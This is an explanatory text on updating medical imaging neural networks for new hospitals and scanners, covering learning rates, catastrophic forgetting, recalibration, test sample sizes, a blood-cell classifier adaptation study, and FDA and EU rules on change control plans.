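SGD carries weights, not gradients, to a new hospital and calculates a new gradient from that hospital's patients at every step, so Stember and Shalu have a weaker case when they object that a pretrained network's gradients would suit the new hospital badly. But the old learning rate can be unsuitable. If a new scanner doubles every brightness value, the curvature λ of a squared-error loss quadruples. At a learning rate of 0.6, each step leaves 40% of the distance to the best fit when λ = 1, but overshoots and makes the distance 1.4 times as large when λ = 4. Rescaling the new scans to the old brightness range solves this particular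 problem without labels.

### Locked models and models that keep learning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a range of ways to update such software. At one end, the manufacturer changes the network once a year or less, and the device is mainly "locked", which means its weights stay fixed between updates. At the other end, the device changes continuously as it receives new data. The FDA uses the term "continuous learning" for changes that software makes automatically, without a person reviewing each one. An update can be global, with the same new weights for every hospital, or local, with different weights for different sites.

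Each periodic update to a locked model has a definite start, because training begins from the last released weights and uses a fixed set of patients. Developers can therefore choose the training time by cross-validation or with a method that needs no validation set. But the network can't adapt between updates. If a hospital changes its scanner in January and the next update comes in December, the hospital itself must check the network or stop using it.

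Automatic updates shorten this delay only if correct labels arrive quickly, and labels collected in routine care can be wrong. If doctors order biopsies only for patients the network flags, for example, the patients it misses are recorded as healthy. A network trained on those records learns to miss similar cases, and changing the optimiser would not correct the labels.

### How an update can erase an earlier skill

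Continued training can also make a network worse at something it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The earlier example of a marker and a lesion shows how. At the first hospital, diseased patients have +3 for the marker and +1 for the lesion. At the second, they have −3 and +1. Healthy patients have the opposite values, and a positive score means disease. Gradient descent starts from zero and fits labels of +1 and −1 by least squares:

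| Training | Marker weight | Lesion weight | Diseased patient's score, first hospital | Diseased patient's score, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| Then fine-tuned at the second | −0.24 | 0.28 | −0.44 | 1.00 |
| Both hospitals together | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning corrects every error at the second hospital but makes the network misclassify every patient at the first. A solution that works at both hospitals exists, but gradients from the second hospital's patients contain no information about patients at the first. Stopping early can help, because the network classifies every patient at both hospitals correctly between 44% and 69% of the way through fine-tuning. Finding that interval requires labelled data from patients at both hospitals.

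The usual defence against forgetting is to keep earlier patients' scans in the training set, which requires permission to store them and, if the update happens elsewhere, to share them. Forgetting is harmless if the second hospital uses its own copy of the network and the first keeps the original. It matters when every hospital receives the same updated network, or when one hospital uses an old and a new scanner side by side.

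DNE has no built-in protection either. It scores networks on the current training set, so if that set contains only the second hospital's patients, a mutation can ruin the results at the first hospital without lowering the network's score.

### One update at a new hospital

Suppose a second hospital wants to use the imaginary hospital's network, which detects 90% of cases at home. It should begin by running the unchanged network on its own labelled patients. The table shows how well such a test can tell a network that still detects 90% of cases from one that now detects only 70%:

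| Diseased patients tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing at 90% sensitivity | Chance of passing at 70% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 93% | 38% |
| 20 | 4 | 96% | 24% |
| 50 | 9 | 98% | 4% |

The hospital needs healthy patients too, to count false alarms, but those are usually easier to find.

If the network fails, the simplest fix is to change the cut-off. Chapagai and colleagues' network needed a new one at Stanford, where it missed nearly every case of oedema. The hospital could lower the cut-off until the network flags 18 of its 20 diseased patients. The true sensitivity would then lie between 68% and 97%, with 95% probability. If the network flagged 45 of 50 diseased patients instead, the range would narrow to between 78% and 95%.

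A new hospital can choose a cut-off without labels by flagging the same share of patients as at the first hospital, but this works only if the disease is equally common at both. In Zech and colleagues' study, the prevalence of pneumonia differed greatly between hospitals.

Recalibration corrects the probabilities as well. If s is the network's score before its conversion to a probability, the hospital fits two numbers, a and b, and uses

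p = 1/(1 + e^(−(as + b)))

Suppose the new scanner lowers every score by 2. A patient whose score was 1 now has −1, and the predicted probability of disease falls from 0.73 to 0.27. Setting a = 1 and b = 2 restores the original probability. Fitting only two numbers carries little risk of overfitting, but it can't change the order in which the network ranks patients as long as a is positive. Recalibration would therefore do little for Hickman and colleagues' Hologic network, which ranked GE mammograms barely better than chance. In such a case, the hospital must fine-tune the weights or find another network.

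After any of these changes, the hospital needs to test the network again on labelled patients whose data played no part in them, and then monitor it in use. A shift in the scans' average brightness, or in the share of patients flagged, may indicate a problem and can be detected without labels. But such a shift may only mean that different patients are coming to the hospital, and the network can also get worse without one. Measuring sensitivity requires confirmed diagnoses, and a hospital with one case a month needs 20 months to collect 20.

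A hospital can return to the previous version without new labels if it has kept the old weights, cut-off and image processing. But if it updated the network because the old version failed on a new scanner, it may have to go back to reading scans without the network.

### Adapting a blood-cell classifier

In *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation*, Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could adapt to new laboratories with few labels. They trained it on microscope images from Barcelona and Munich to recognise six types of blood cell, then adapted it separately to eight other image collections. They fine-tuned it on 100 labelled images from each of the four large collections and 20 to 25 from each of three small ones. They used none from the eighth because the network already classified its images well.

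They considered the fine-tuning settings critical, which supports Stember and Shalu's point that gradient training is sensitive to its settings. They chose the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs by three-fold cross-validation within the fine-tuning images, so they didn't need extra labelled images. With 20 images, that means training on 13 or 14 and checking on the other 6 or 7.

These are the average accuracies of the versions they compared:

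| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training on the Barcelona and Munich images | 48% |
| No fine-tuning | 59% |
| Fine-tuning the last layers only | 71% |
| Fine-tuning on images from mixed sources | 74% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network, without colour adjustment | 84% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network, with colour adjustment | 89% |

Adjusting the colours so that all images look similar requires no labels, but it helped far less than fine-tuning did. The final version exceeded 80% on every collection. Gradient training can therefore adapt to a new source with 100 images or fewer, and it can be tuned on those same images.

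The result for mixed sources suggests that adding images from elsewhere, a common way to limit forgetting, can hold back adaptation. However, the description of the mixture is unclear because it includes images from outside the two original sources. Chossegros and colleagues don't report retesting the adapted networks on the Barcelona and Munich images, so the study doesn't show how much the networks forgot.

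Measuring these accuracies took many more labels than fine-tuning did. The seven collections used for fine-tuning each had between 222 and 103,366 other labelled images for testing. A laboratory with only 100 labelled images could have adapted the network in the same way, but its estimate of the network's accuracy would have been much less precise. Labels were necessary even for the collection that needed no fine-tuning, to confirm that the network already worked there.

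Rare cells remained a problem. In one large collection from Munich, the adapted network found only 13% of the basophils, which make up 0.4% of the cells. Chossegros and colleagues found that using more fine-tuning images hardly changed overall accuracy but helped with rare types. However, they controlled the mix of cell types in those images, and a laboratory that labelled 100 cells from the Munich collection at random would have a 65% chance of getting no basophils.

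A hospital should be cautious about applying these numbers to scans. The study counts images rather than patients and doesn't describe keeping all of a patient's cells in either the training set or the test set, so its accuracies may be too high.

### What a new scanner would cost

Suppose the imaginary hospital replaces its scanner and manages to label 100 patients scanned on the new one, 50 of them with the disease. It could use them like this, with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients at each step:

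| Step | Labelled patients from the new scanner |
|---|---|
| Test the unchanged network | 40 |
| If it fails, fine-tune it and choose the settings by cross-validation | The same 40, plus 20 more |
| Set the cut-off | The same 60, using predictions from cross-validation |
| Test the updated network | The remaining 40 |
| Return to the old version | None |

If the unchanged network passes the first test, the hospital has used data from 40 patients and can keep the other 60 for monitoring. If it fails, the hospital needs all 100 patients for the update, as many as it had when it built the network. If the original data took four years to collect, the new data may take just as long.

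Tuning does not require setting aside any of these patients solely for that purpose, whereas a separate validation set of 20 would reduce the fine-tuning set from 60 to 40. The final test sets aside more patients, 40, but DNE would need them too.

Even a test on 40 patients, 20 of them diseased, gives weak protection against repeated updates. An update that lowers sensitivity to 70% has a 24% chance of passing. If a hospital tried five such updates, each tested on new patients, the chance that at least one would pass would be 74%. A network that updated itself every week would soon need more test patients than a hospital with a few dozen cases a year could supply.

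### What the US rules ask for

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

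FDA issued the current edition of the guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), that August. It recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, the listed changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and must stay within the device's intended use. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer can take another route that meets the law's requirements. In January 2025 the agency published a separate draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their lifecycle.

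In the 2024 edition, the FDA uses "tuning data" for what researchers often call validation data, and it treats tuning as part of training. It mentions cross-validation as a helpful technique. Its expectations for test data are stricter. Test patients should be independent of the training and tuning patients, represent the people the device is meant for, and generally come from several other sites. A manufacturer that plans to reuse test patients should explain how it will prevent earlier results from influencing later versions.

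The FDA also expects a manufacturer to set acceptance criteria in advance and to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. Comparing only with the previous version could hide a gradual decline. If each update may lower sensitivity by up to two percentage points, five updates could lower it by ten. The manufacturer should not release a change that fails its tests, and the plan should cover monitoring and, where applicable, a return to an earlier version.

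One hypothetical example in the guidance is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes in chest radiographs. Its manufacturer wants to retrain it for higher sensitivity and extend it to new X-ray machines. The plan allows both changes if the software passes the tests, including one for statistically equivalent performance on the new and old machines. Training the software to detect a collapsed lung would need a new submission, even with the same images, because that change isn't in the plan.

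Showing equivalence takes many patients. If the true sensitivity is 90% on both machines, a study needs about 150 diseased patients per machine to have an 80% chance of showing that the two sensitivities differ by less than 10 percentage points, and about 620 per machine for a margin of 5 points. The imaginary hospital has 50, so a manufacturer would have to pool patients from many hospitals.

The FDA is willing to consider plans with automatic updates, but says they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. None of its examples includes a device that learns by itself. The manufacturer does any retraining and tests the result before release. Because the examples are all hypothetical, they don't establish whether the agency has authorised an imaging device that learns continuously, but they do show that it has a way to allow frequent improvements without continuous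 learning.

### What the EU rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 10, as adopted, requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, so scans from one hospital may not be enough for a product intended for use in many hospitals.

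The Act uses "validation" for tuning. The validation data can be part of the training set, with a fixed or variable split, so cross-validation fits the definition. The testing data must provide an independent evaluation before the product goes on sale.

The 2024 text also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training, as when missed cases are recorded as healthy. Substantial modifications require a new assessment, but changes that the provider specified at the initial assessment don't count as substantial. This exemption works much like the American change control plan.

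None of these high-risk requirements applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt, gives the new starting date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than the previous date. The amendment lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where product laws already give equal protection. It also lets companies process sensitive personal data in more circumstances, under strict safeguards, to find and correct biases.

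Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that machinery obtained an exemption from these overlapping obligations, but medical devices did not. In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing medical devices from most of the Act, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that it largely kept the Commission's proposal. The same day, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies with a commercial interest in independent testing, warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. The committee's vote doesn't itself change the law, so the 2028 date stands for now.

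### What a different optimiser would change

Stember and Shalu identify a conflict between having small datasets and needing to adapt the network often. Each new scanner can require labelled patient images, expert time and new evidence that the network still works. If finding, labelling and checking one patient's images takes half an hour, 100 patients take 50 hours, and a hospital with several scanners may have to repeat this for each one.

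Other criticisms of SGD depend on how a hospital chooses to use it. With a locked model, each round of training has a definite start and end. Cross-validation and preset settings remove the need for a separate validation set, and a network that passes its local test needs no training at the new site.

DNE would need labels at a new site for both training and testing. Switching to it would also add paperwork, because the FDA says a manufacturer should describe and justify optimisation methods if retraining will change them.

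A network with a perfect training score at the new site would still need a local test, since the DNE networks for tumours at the back of the eye had perfect training scores and still misclassified test images. DNE could reduce the number of updates hospitals need if its networks kept their accuracy on unfamiliar scanners more often than those trained by SGD. The neuroblastoma results give some reason to investigate this, but Purkayastha and colleagues needed labels for the outside scans to measure the evolved network's accuracy on them.
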